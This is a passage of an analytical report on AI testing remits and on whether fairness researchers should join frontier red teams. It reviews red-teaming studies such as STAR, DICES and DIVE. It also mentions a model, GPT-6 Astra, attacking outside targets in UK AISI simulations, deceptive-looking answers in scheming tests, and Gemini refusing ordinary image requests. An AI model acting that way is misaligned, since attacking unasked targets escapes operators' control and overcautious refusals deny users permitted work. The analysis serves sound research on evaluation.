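| US centre | Absent from the mission | Little, unless they could present a harm as a threat to national security |
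| EU code | The developer decides whether it is systemic | Whether the developer assesses it at all |

In Britain, a fairness researcher could ask whether a model's protections against fraud work as well in Punjabi as in English, or whether emotional dependence is worse among disabled people. Either question could reveal unequal treatment without making bias the subject of the study. But the researcher could not easily begin a programme on hiring or lending.

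The US experience suggests that instructions matter more than personnel. In March 2025, WIRED reported that NIST had sent new instructions to scientists working with the US institute. The instructions dropped references to "AI fairness" and asked the scientists to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The scientists had not been replaced, and a fairness researcher who joined them that month would have received the same instructions.

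The EU code leaves the most to judgment, so expertise could make the most difference there. A developer's employee who knows the research on discrimination could argue that a risk is systemic and propose a way to measure it. Staff at the EU's AI Office could question a company that had dismissed the risk in a sentence. But the employee's managers would have to be willing to accept a conclusion that brings more work and outside scrutiny.

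Companies can test for more than governments ask. A remit that leaves out present harms mainly removes a source of pressure to test for them, and gives companies a respectable precedent for leaving them out too.

### The argument from severity

Defenders of narrow remits can argue for a division of labour in which public testers spend their limited time on rare but irreversible harms and leave bias to others. Few people have both the skills and the security clearance to test whether a model would help someone make a weapon, and universities and journalists cannot lawfully obtain the secrets needed to test a model for nuclear risks. Bias is also easier to put right, because a company can retrain the model and a court can compensate the people harmed.

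The reasoning can be written as a simple calculation:

value of a test = chance of the harm × share of that chance the test removes × size of the harm

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model will contribute to an attack that kills a million people, and a test would remove 1% of that chance. The test would save ten lives on average. Now suppose that a chatbot's bad replies will contribute to 100 suicides, and that a different test would prevent a tenth of them. That also saves ten lives, so with these invented figures, neither test deserves priority.

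The result depends heavily on how likely the attack is. If the chance is 1 in 100, the weapons test saves 100 lives on average, and if it is 1 in 100,000, the test saves 0.1. Nobody knows which is closer. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament, that people still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. Critics therefore prefer to spend money on harms that have certainly happened. But the danger could also be greater than people expect, and testing is one of the few ways to find out.

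#### Scale and neglect

Present harms can also be very large in total. If a model helped to screen ten million job applications and wrongly rejected 1% of them, 100,000 people would lose a chance at a job. Most of those losses would be much less serious than a death, but a government that adds up harms should count them.

Someone who fears extinction can answer with an even larger number. By the same formula, a test that removes 1% of a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people saves an expected 80 lives. Counting future generations would make the figure vastly greater. Almost any conceivable catastrophe would then outweigh every present harm, and whoever imagines the largest disaster would control the budget. This is a good reason to distrust the calculation when the probabilities are little more than guesses.

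The severity of catastrophic risks can justify spending most public money on them, but it does not easily justify spending none on bias. Developers, governments and specialist companies already test frontier models for biological dangers, so another such test may remove far less of the remaining risk than the first did. A first serious test for discrimination could find problems that nobody has looked for.

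#### Who bears the harm

Adding up harms also hides who suffers them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that AI's risks were particularly acute for already minoritised groups, and cited the profiling of prisoners and the unfair flagging of workers for discipline. Ministers and company directors have a personal reason to prevent a pandemic because it would threaten them too. They are much less likely to be profiled in prison or unfairly flagged in a warehouse job. Poor countries and neighbourhoods would probably suffer most in a catastrophe as well, but their residents do not have to persuade powerful people that the danger matters.

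Under equality law, a larger benefit elsewhere also does not excuse discrimination. An employer cannot defend it by pointing to money spent on fire safety, for example. A government may reasonably give some risks more of its testers' time than others, but it still owes people some way to find out that a model has treated them unlawfully.

The official remits also do not follow the severity argument consistently. Fraud is common and usually reversible, but it is within the British institute's remit because it is a crime. American purchasing rules cover political slant in a model's answers, which is hardly a catastrophe. These choices reflect each government's priorities at least as much as they reflect any ranking of harms.

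### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics also claim that warnings of extinction make people care less about harms already happening. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain, they showed people news headlines about AI. Some headlines described catastrophic risks, others immediate harms such as bias, and others benefits. Participants then rated how worried they were about different risks.

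Headlines about catastrophe made survey participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which generally concerned them much more. This fits poorly with Kyle's claim, in a letter from the UK government (2025) to a select committee chair, that the change to the British remit "brings us into line with public expectations". People may want a security institute to deal with security, but the survey gives no reason to think they would object if someone also tested for bias.

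The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim. But they measured the effect of a few headlines soon after people read them, not of years of news coverage or lobbying, and the participants were members of the public rather than the officials or donors who pay for tests.

A person can become more afraid of a pandemic without becoming less afraid of losing a job to a biased algorithm, but a tester who spends a day on virology has less time to test hiring systems. Talk of extinction could therefore shift funding away from present harms without reducing public concern about them, if it persuaded the few people who set priorities.

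To show that spending on frontier safety has taken money from present-harms research, critics would need to know what the funders would otherwise have paid for. The British government might have spent the institute's first £100 million on fairness research, on hospitals, or not at all. Research output offers little support for a simple trade-off, since papers on AI ethics more than tripled between 2020 and 2025 while safety papers grew even faster. The clearest documented loss for bias testing is the British decision of February 2025, for which Kyle cited national security and crime.

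## Experiments on whether a tester's background changes the findings

A broader remit would let fairness and accountability researchers test frontier models, but it would improve the tests only if these researchers found problems that other testers miss. Results from individual red teams can't show whether they do, because nobody gave the same model to a different team under the same conditions. A few experiments provide better evidence by comparing results from people with different backgrounds who attacked the same model or judged the same conversations or images.

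Most of these experiments compared demographic groups, while the proposal is to include people with a particular research training. Three characteristics of a tester are easy to confuse:

- demographic identity, such as race, sex or age
- lived experience of a harm, such as having lost a job offer because of prejudice
- research training, such as knowing how to design a study of discrimination in hiring

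A woman may never have met discrimination at work, and a man may have studied it for twenty years.

### STAR: matching testers to the groups they target

The most carefully structured experiment took place at Google DeepMind in January 2024. For *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people in the United States attacked an unnamed proprietary model in 8,360 conversations. Before each conversation, a program filled in a template with the rule the tester should make the model break, how aggressive to be and what kind of user to imitate. The tester then chose a topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the template also included a group to target, such as Black women. The team aimed to have members of that group carry out half of these attacks and outsiders the other half.

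Two other people then judged whether the model had broken the rule, on a four-point scale, and explained their reasons. Normally both belonged to the targeted group, but the team also collected judgments from outsiders for comparison. If the two ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations before giving another rating. The team kept all three ratings, so averaging did not hide a minority view.

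| Outcome | Members of the targeted group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged that the model broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | Below 0.01 |
| Judged that the model broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Made the model break the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Made the model break any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

By the usual convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant, so only the gap on hate speech does.

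#### Judging and attacking

Group members objected more often to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders objected more often when the model did not challenge a user's prejudiced remark. Outsiders were also more willing to excuse an answer because it had a disclaimer.

There is no independent standard for these judgments, so the extra nine points could reflect real harms that outsiders overlooked or answers that most people would consider acceptable. Weidinger and colleagues argue that people have the most legitimate say about offence against their own group. That is reasonable for hate speech but less so for unequal decisions, because a job applicant cannot tell from one rejection whether a model scores their whole group lower.

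The results for attacks give less support to the idea that membership makes someone a better red teamer. Based on the p-values, the true gap on the assigned rule could plausibly be anywhere from nine points in the outsiders' favour to three in the members' favour. On breaking any rule, members could be anywhere from about one point worse to 13 points better. The experiment did not establish an advantage for members, though a moderate one is still possible.

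#### The effect of the instructions

The instructions seem to have influenced which topics came up much more than the testers' identities influenced the results. Weidinger and colleagues clustered sampled conversations from several exercises by subject. The three clusters on racism, gender or racial bias, and hatred of particular groups contained 51% of the sample from their own exercise, 15% of the sample from an earlier Anthropic exercise, and 7% of the sample from DEF CON. The exercises used different models and people, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the gap is large.

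This suggests that a fairness researcher who writes the instructions could have more influence than one who only carries them out. It also shows how easily instructions can produce the findings their author expects. In a sample of conversations that ordinary users had flagged for bad model behavior, only 6% fell into those three clusters. Users mostly complained about things like poor advice, code and refusals. They may have missed subtle bias, and people whom a model treats unfairly often have no other answers to compare theirs with.

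### How judgments vary by group in DICES and DIVE

Two Google-led datasets measure disagreement about safety on a larger scale. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents judgments of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a similar dataset for images.

| | DICES, larger set | DICES, smaller set | DIVE |
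|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 990 conversations | 350 conversations | 1,000 prompts, each with an image |
| Raters | 173 in India and the US | 123 in the US | 637 in 30 groups |
| Ratings per item | 60–70 | 123, or 104 after quality checks | 20–30 |
| Balanced by | Country and gender | Age, gender and ethnicity | Age, gender and ethnicity |

Most safety datasets have three to five ratings per item, which is too few to distinguish differences between groups from differences between individuals.

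#### Conversations

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed both DICES sets with a statistical model that accounted for how strict each rater was and how harmful each conversation was. Ethnicity alone made no clear difference for most groups. Gender probably made some difference, but the estimated chance that it was large was only 38%.

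Combinations of characteristics mattered more. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than White raters of either sex. A red team that recruited "Asian women" as a single category could therefore get very different results depending on whom it hired. But the estimate for East Asian women rests on few people, since the data included only 24 East Asian raters, men and women combined. Adding the combinations also improved the model only slightly, raising the share of variation attributed to the raters' characteristics and the round of data collection from 28.1% to 29.7%.

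Groups of raters can differ little on average but widely on particular items. In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agreed to wait. About 16 of the 23 Black raters (70%) called this unsafe, compared with about 9 of the 25 White raters (36%). Homan and colleagues chose the example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

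#### Images

For DIVE, people rated how harmful they found an image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The table gives the probability that a rater from the group named first would give a higher score than a rater from the second. A figure of 50% would mean no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 55% | 52% |
| Black and White raters | 57% | 53% |
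| Generation Z and Generation X | 50.3% | 50.2% |

These differences are statistically significant because the dataset contains almost 32,000 responses, but they are small. If scores followed a bell curve, 57% would correspond to a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gaps by sex and ethnicity shrank by more than half when people considered harm to others. Clear instructions to think about other people may therefore provide some of the benefit of a more varied team.

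Rastogi and colleagues also estimated how often a different set of raters would change the verdict on an image. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then compared the averages. Of the 450 bias items, the Black, Latino and South Asian groups each flagged 24 to 28 (5–6%) that the other raters would probably have passed. The figure for ordinary images is probably lower, because the team deliberately chose items on which earlier raters had disagreed.

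Rastogi and colleagues tested whether a small open language model could imitate each group, which could be a cheaper way for a company to get these judgments. Telling the model which group to represent raised the correlation between its ratings and that group's from about 0.02 to 0.23, which is still far too low to replace people. Much stronger models now exist and might do better.

### Trained raters compared with the public

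Both datasets also include judgments by people with professional training in safety policy. This is the closest these experiments come to testing the effect of training, and the two datasets show opposite results.

In the smaller DICES set, Google's in-house safety experts disagreed with the majority of public raters on 34% of conversations. The experts rated 30% of the conversations (about 105) unsafe when the public majority did not, and the reverse happened in 4% (14). The experts therefore appear much more sensitive, but part of the gap comes from counting the public's votes by majority, so that a conversation 45 of 104 people called unsafe still counted as "safe".

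In DIVE, five raters trained in safety guidelines had already judged each image. They missed many items compared with the public, especially on bias, but the way the team selected images guaranteed that they would seem to miss a lot. The team had chosen images partly because the submitter considered them unsafe while most of the trained raters did not. The team also had no demographic information about the trained raters, so it could not separate the effect of their training from that of their identities.

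Neither comparison is very informative about fairness researchers. Someone who has learned to apply a company's content policy knows what the company prohibits, but a researcher who studies discrimination may question the policy itself or test for harms it does not mention. Weidinger and colleagues had doctors and other medical professionals judge conversations about health, but did not compare them with laypeople.

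Raters with similar training can also reach different judgments. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI often disagreed, and in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists with similar training agreed even less, despite having the same instructions. Clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) agreed well with one another when using a structured rubric, so the design of the rating task may matter as much as the rater's profession.

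### Testers chosen for their experience of a harm

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* describes an experiment that selected testers for their experience of a particular prejudice. South Koreans often look down on graduates of universities outside the Seoul area, including in hiring and dating. The researchers recruited 20 students and graduates of such universities after asking applicants about their experiences of this prejudice. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, express the prejudice.

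They made 82 attempts and considered 52 successful. Some drew on their own lives. A private tutor had heard that parents in certain neighbourhoods rejected tutors from regional universities, and asked the model to play such a parent after an interview. An outsider might not have thought of that situation.

The experiment had no comparison group, so it cannot show that outsiders would have found less. Participants also judged whether their own attempts had succeeded. Those who were more sensitive to bias recorded more successes (a correlation of 0.49), but they may have been quicker to count an answer as harmful rather than better at provoking one.

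The effect on the testers is much clearer. Their distress rose by about 1.1 standard deviations of the change scores, a large effect, and they became more conscious of stigma. Their regard for their own group fell, although their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers had screened out seven applicants at risk of renewed trauma, monitored everyone throughout and arranged a meditation break. Even so, they recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 because of worrying reactions. Yet 14 participants wanted more time, and many felt they were protecting others.

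### Whose concerns enter the test design

In these experiments, the researchers had already decided which harms to test for. Interviews with red teamers show how that choice is made in practice.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people in eight countries who create or reuse collections of hostile prompts. All had backgrounds in computer science, and none had worked on red teaming with experts from other fields. Nineteen studied only single exchanges, an approach that would miss harms that develop over a long conversation.

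Concerns could disappear at several points:

- People who reused a public dataset usually accepted its categories of harm, so a harm that its authors had left out stayed out.
- One person selected mostly prompts about illegal activity because fake news about celebrities seemed less severe.
- A team building a test about social stigma asked people for examples and read the literature, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States.
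- Some relied on automatic filters to find harmful prompts, which also limited them to the filters' definitions.

These choices are defensible, since every test has to leave something out. But a mistake in a popular dataset can spread to everyone who reuses it, and the interviewees rarely questioned the categories they had inherited.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also conclude that a person's training shaped how they understood red teaming. They classify 20 of the 22 people interviewed as treating it as a search for as many different successful attacks as possible. The other two treated it as detecting inappropriate content, which the paper links to training in natural language processing. The evidence for this link is thin, because 14 of the 22 described their expertise as language models or natural language processing, and at least 12 of those 14 must have treated red teaming as a search.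 The interviews are better evidence of what a group of computer scientists leaves out than of what people from another discipline would add.

Most of those interviewed were doctoral students, and only three worked in industry. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 practitioners in China, including product managers and both in-house and outsourced red teamers. They found that vulnerable red teamers were marginalised and that subtle risks to vulnerable users could go unseen until after release. They attribute such problems partly to resistance and inertia within organisations. If that is right, a company could hire someone who notices a harm and still do nothing about it, because that person has too little standing for colleagues to listen.

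### The experiment that would answer the question

The table shows which characteristics each study varied:

| Study | Demographic identity | Lived experience of the harm | Research training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Varied | Not measured separately | Medical and fact-checking experts took part, but without a comparison |
| Aroyo and colleagues | Varied | Not measured | Company safety experts and the public |
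| Rastogi and colleagues | Varied | Not measured | Raters trained in policy and the public |
| *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* | All from the targeted group | Required of everyone | Not varied |
| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | Not compared | Not compared | All computer scientists |

None of these experiments compared what fairness researchers and AI safety researchers found when testing the same model. The evidence that identity affects judgments therefore only indirectly supports including fairness researchers. A company could respond to that evidence by hiring a more varied group of ordinary raters, without including any fairness researchers.

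A direct test would be fairly simple. A developer could recruit 20 researchers from each field, with a similar mix of sex, ethnicity and languages in each group, and have everyone test the same version of a model for 40 hours. The researchers could spend half the time on assigned topics and half on topics of their own choice, which would separate skill at finding problems from the choice of what to look for. Judges from several fields would then rate each finding without knowing who had made it.

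The red teaming would take 1,600 hours, almost exactly as many as Weidinger and colleagues used. At $100 an hour, which most of GPT-4's outside testers earned, it would cost $160,000, not counting the judging. For a frontier developer, reluctance to publish the results would probably be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

### What a different team adds

Such an experiment should not simply reward the team that finds the most problems. In a hypothetical case, a first team finds 40 problems in a model, and the developer can add either a similar team or a different one.

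| Second team | Problems it finds | Already found by the first team | New problems | Combined total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 40 | 32 | 8 | 48 |
| Different | 20 | 4 | 16 | 56 |

The different team finds half as many problems but adds twice as many new ones. It may well be narrow, with strong assumptions about which harms matter, and still broaden the testing overall. Fairness researchers' blind spots are therefore not enough reason to leave them out, unless the existing testers have the same ones.

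The overlap also affects how many problems a developer believes remain. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping, and the same formula can be applied here:

estimated total = first team's findings × second team's findings ÷ shared findings

With the similar team, the estimate is 40 × 40 ÷ 32 = 50, so the developer might think it had found all but two of the problems. With the different team, the estimate is 40 × 20 ÷ 4 = 200, which would leave 144 undiscovered. The formula assumes that one team finding a problem doesn't change the chance that the other finds it. Similar teams tend to miss the same problems, which makes their estimate too low, while teams that deliberately look in different places can make it too high. The true total is unknown, but agreement between similar testers is poor evidence that few problems remain.

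#### Severity and cost

Counting problems treats them all as equally serious. Suppose the different team's 16 new problems are all mildly stereotyped jokes, while one of the similar team's eight lets a novice get working instructions for a dangerous pathogen. Almost any developer should prefer the similar team. But if the eight are minor variations on a known jailbreak, and one of the 16 causes a hiring tool to mark down thousands of applicants, the different team is more valuable.

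Red teaming often stops before anyone can tell these cases apart. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that exercises end once harmful content appears, without measuring what a user could do with it. They propose dividing people's performance on a harmful task with the model by their performance with ordinary tools such as web search. If people scored 30% with the model and 10% without it, the ratio would be 3. This ratio works for misuse, but discrimination requires a different measure, such as how many people receive a worse decision and how much they lose.

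The time each team needs can also reverse the ranking. If the similar team needs 160 hours because it already knows the developer's systems, it spends an average of 20 hours for each of its eight new problems. If the different team needs 640 hours, including training and support, it spends an average of 40 hours for each of its 16. The different team would then be worth choosing only if its new problems were, on average, at least twice as serious as the similar team's.

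Developers could collect most of this information without a special experiment. For each problem, they could record which testers found it, whether anyone else did, how long it took to find and how judges from more than one field rated its severity. If system cards reported these results, outsiders could see how much each team had added.

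## The assumptions each community would bring to a test

Fairness and accountability researchers could broaden frontier testing even if their outlook is narrow, as long as they overlook different things than existing testers do. Whether they do depends on what each community assumes about harm, evidence and authority.

### Four points of comparison

| Question | Fairness and accountability researchers | Existential-risk community |
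|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm? | Losses that particular people suffer now, often unequally | Death or loss of control on a vast scale, even if it has never happened |
| Where does it come from? | The institutions that build and use a system | The abilities and behaviour of the model |
| What counts as evidence? | Audits, records and accounts of actual use | Capability tests, simulations and reasoning about future systems |
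| Who may judge? | The people affected and those who study their situation | Technical and scientific specialists |

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Birhane, Ruane and colleagues warn against "abstract speculation at the expense of currently existing harms to actual people". In KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender gave examples of such harms, including those to workers, the environment, education and health care.

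The two sides also explain harm differently. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* dealt with accidents, which it defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". In 2023, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors wrote that AI's harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". In *Things I Read About AI in 2026*, Salvaggio (2026) welcomed a papal encyclical for recognising AI as "a tool of power consolidation".

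These starting points would lead people to interpret the same result differently. In UK AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked outside targets, but hardly ever when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Someone worried about loss of control would stress that the model attacked outside targets without being told to. An accountability researcher would ask why the operator had left the connection open and who would be held responsible for the damage.

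Each community's standard of evidence suits the harm it was made for. Auditors can examine records of discrimination, but they have no such records for a catastrophe that has not happened. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that only safety papers tried to imagine the world after artificial general intelligence. Birhane and colleagues classed ethics papers that relied on thought experiments as abstract, and wanted fewer of them.

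The two communities often differ over who should judge a system. Birhane and colleagues want AI ethics to be "guided by the lived experiences and perspective" of the people worst affected. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often treat alignment as a formal property that someone can verify, which leaves the judgment to people who can run the test. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found work in both fields that asks the people affected what a safe system must do.

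#### Disagreement within each community

Birhane and colleagues divide AI ethics into philosophical, mathematical and critical work. A mathematician might respond to a biased hiring tool by trying to close the gap in its scores, while a critical scholar might ask whether employers should score people at all. The existential-risk community is also divided. Roytburg and Miller describe Nick Bostrom as expecting superintelligence to turn out either very well or catastrophically, and Eliezer Yudkowsky as believing that any superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. A tester who agreed with Yudkowsky would have little faith in thresholds that let development continue once a company adds safeguards.

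Papers that discuss both fields seldom reject a concern outright. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model examine 163 of them and record each paper's stance on the risks and remedies it discussed. Of 1,254 such stances, 71% were endorsements, 26% were endorsements with conditions and 1.4% were rejections. Many of the endorsements presumably concern the paper's own field, so the figures do not show that the communities agree, but they do suggest that most people who write about both fields could work on the same test.

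### How narrow fairness research is

Three studies presented at FAccT, the field's own conference, support the worry that fairness researchers would bring a limited view.

#### American data

Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *WEIRD FAccTs*, reviewed the 416 papers that FAccT published from 2018 to 2022. The title refers to people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. In 128 papers, the team could tell which countries the human data came from:

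| Origin of the people studied | FAccT | CHI |
|---|---|---|
| Western countries only | 84% | 76% |
| Non-Western countries only | 7% | 18% |
| Both | 9% | 6% |

The FAccT papers were more Western than those at CHI, the main conference in the neighbouring field of human-computer interaction, and 63% of the FAccT papers used only American data.

Many papers reused the same few datasets. The most common was Adult Income, which comes from an American national survey and appeared in 23 papers. Records from COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, appeared in 21.

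Septiandri and colleagues credit researchers who collected their own data with making the field more diverse. But they found no statistically significant difference between those researchers' papers and papers that used existing datasets, so the evidence that collecting new data helps is weak. Leaving testing to safety researchers wouldn't help either, since their papers study human subjects much less often.

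#### American categories

For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues at Google interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who had worked with marginalised Indian communities or on social justice. The team argued that fairness research had taken its main categories, race and gender, from American public debate and many of its definitions from American law.

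Those categories can cause a test to miss discrimination. Suppose a tester gives a model pairs of job applications that are identical except for the name, which is common among white Americans in one and among Black Americans in the other. The model might treat both alike and still mark down applicants whose surnames suggest they are Dalits, members of the most oppressed caste groups. The tester would find no bias, and an Indian employer might rely on that result.

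Indirect clues to a person's background also work differently in India. American postcodes often indicate race because of past segregation, but in many Indian cities slums and expensive houses share a postcode. Some clues change meaning even within India. One interviewee said a motorbike was a nuisance in Mumbai but marked its owner as the richest person in a village.

Ideas about what is fair differ too. India's constitution provides for reservations, which set aside places for Dalits and other disadvantaged groups. Depending on the policy, these quotas can cover 30% to 80% of places. A tester who defined fairness as ignoring group membership would report them as discrimination.

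Replacing one list of groups with another would not correct any errors in the data. At the time, about half of India's population had no internet access. Women often borrowed phones, so an app might attribute one person's behaviour to another. Some lending apps treated a daily call to one's parents, or more than 58 stored contacts, as a sign of good credit. Sambasivan and colleagues warn that adapting a model's fairness to India without dealing with such problems "can be window dressing".

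The interviews are a good guide to what to test for, but they don't measure how often a given model discriminates. They also show why a developer could not cover India by adding an American fairness researcher to its team.

#### Missing groups

Birhane and colleagues read the main parts of 526 FAccT and AIES papers published from 2018 to 2021. They classified 52% as concrete, meaning they dealt with an existing technology, particular people or a specific setting. About 40% did not mention unequal effects on anyone, and another 31% mentioned them without much discussion. Based on the share in each category, at most about 35% of all the papers named an affected group. Race and gender were by far the most common dimensions.

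The field was improving. The share of papers with no mention of unequal effects fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021, while the share with substantial discussion rose from 12% to 37%. More recent papers may well be better still.

Work on COMPAS shows that even research on a real system can go wrong. Many researchers tested fairness formulas on its records without asking what the records measured. Reoffending usually means being arrested again, and police do not arrest all lawbreakers at the same rate. A researcher could make the predictions fairer by some formula without correcting for those unequal arrest rates.

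Some of the classification depends on the team's politics. Birhane and colleagues called a small number of papers "inadequate", including one that modelled affirmative action in university admissions without accounting for past injustice. A reader who thought the model useful within its stated limits could reasonably disagree. A developer that recruited testers only from this critical school would get sharp questions about power, but those testers might be less patient with a modest measurement.

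So fairness researchers are largely right to be criticised as too narrow, but that is a reason to choose them from more countries and specialities, not to exclude them. Existing testers have done little to fill these gaps, and their reports seldom cover discrimination of any kind.

### Scepticism about what AI can do

Some critics of the AI industry doubt that its products can do much. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the belief that ethics researchers are "AI capability deniers" among the oversimplified stories that spread when the fields avoid each other. The story has some basis in the work of a few prominent people. Such doubt matters for testing because someone who expects a model to fail may not look hard for dangerous abilities.

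#### The parrot argument from 2021 to 2026

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could become too big. Much of the paper was about the environmental harm from training and how hard it is to know what very large datasets contain. They recommended weighing that harm first, documenting the data and looking for alternatives to ever larger models.

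*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that a language model repeats patterns in text without understanding them, and that its output is "not grounded in communicative intent, any model of the world", or any idea of what the reader is thinking. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a forum essay, argues that critics of language models never defined the "stochastic parrot" claim clearly, and that it is refuted on some readings and still valid on others.

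Testers need to distinguish what a model means from what it can do. A model may have no intention to communicate and still write a program that breaks into a computer, so the philosophical debate about meaning doesn't affect a cybersecurity test. But the claim that models only recombine text and therefore cannot do difficult work is wrong about current systems. GPT-6 Astra, for example, broke into well-protected software in OpenAI's tests. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) argues that that description applied to models trained only to predict text, which were nothing like today's.

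The paper's authors have continued to criticise the industry, though with different emphases. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con* in 2025. The programme notes for Techtonic's *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025) link to a study in which AI saved its users only 3% of their time on average. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender argued that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. A month later, she discussed exploitative labour and environmental damage in the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026).

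Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, reports that Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, says large AI data centres are not really necessary. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Gebru, published an update in 2026 called *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. Salvaggio (2026) draws on the update in a line-by-line reading of the original paper. He finds it hardest to accept the claim that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, since companies train chatbots on people's reactions.

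Others have moved further. In *on flocks*, published on Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio steps back from comparing AI agents to parrots. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, keep the comparison but say the real issue is "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". Yet *Critical AI*, on Guest's website olivia.science, also repeats the flat claim that AI cannot produce proper academic work. That is hard to reconcile with Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study, in which one OpenAI model scored more than 3,500 papers and another did a detailed thematic analysis. Guest studies AI literacy rather than testing models for bias, so this view is a poor guide to what a fairness researcher on a red team would think.

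#### Whether a sceptic would search less hard

A sceptic who is free to decide when to stop testing would probably give up early. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 200 attempts. A tester who stops after 50 attempts has a 22% chance of seeing it succeed, while one who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance. Both could honestly report what they saw, but the first would probably report that the model could not do the task.

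No published experiment has compared sceptics with other testers in this way. A developer could reduce the danger by fixing the number of attempts in advance. It also need not ask fairness researchers to look for hacking abilities. Their doubts about superintelligence hardly matter if they study bias in hiring instead.

Scepticism can also improve a test. A doubter is more likely to ask whether a model had seen the answers in training, or whether people could have done as well with a search engine. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite an ethics paper that argues that fears about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. A medical chatbot that works badly can hurt people because its owner believed the advertising. A tester who looks only for signs that a model is too capable may overlook that kind of harm.

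The notes for "Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast" (2026), an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, call AI safety advocates "grifters". People who hold that opinion might refuse to work with Apollo Research, and Apollo's staff might prefer not to work with them. But few ethics papers are confrontational, so a developer could easily find other ethics researchers.

#### The same question for existential-risk testers

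A person convinced that advanced AI is dangerous has the opposite temptation, to keep searching until something alarming appears. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of giving a deceptive-looking answer in any one scenario, it has a 64% chance of giving at least one over 20 independent scenarios. A report that described only the alarming case would mislead readers as badly as the sceptic's report. Publishing the number of attempts, as Apollo did for Astra, helps with both problems.

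These testers may also search less hard for harms that do not require a highly capable model. One paper that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote challenges the assumption that "more compute equals more capability, and thus more potential harm". COMPAS is a good counterexample because it could affect a defendant's freedom even though it could not hold a conversation. A frontier model may likewise do the most harm through a routine task, such as sorting benefit claims, that tests of dangerous abilities do not include.

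Safeguards can themselves cause harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier work in which methods for reducing toxic speech made language models more biased against marginalised groups. A tester who counted only how often a model refused bad requests would score such a method as an improvement. Someone who studies discrimination would be more likely to check whose harmless messages it had blocked.

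### Google's Gemini image generator

Google's attempt to correct bias in its image generator is a well-known example of a safeguard that backfired. In February 2024 the company let its Gemini chatbot create pictures of people. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people to avoid the stereotypes of earlier image generators.

Within three weeks, users were sharing Gemini-generated pictures of Black and Asian people in Second World War German uniforms, and of American founders who were not white. Gemini also refused some ordinary requests for pictures of white people. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the responses "completely unacceptable". Google did not begin to restore the feature until late August, with a newer image model.

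Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, said the tuning had not allowed for prompts that should clearly not produce a range of people, which accounts for the soldiers. He also said the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, so it treated harmless prompts as sensitive, which accounts for the refusals.

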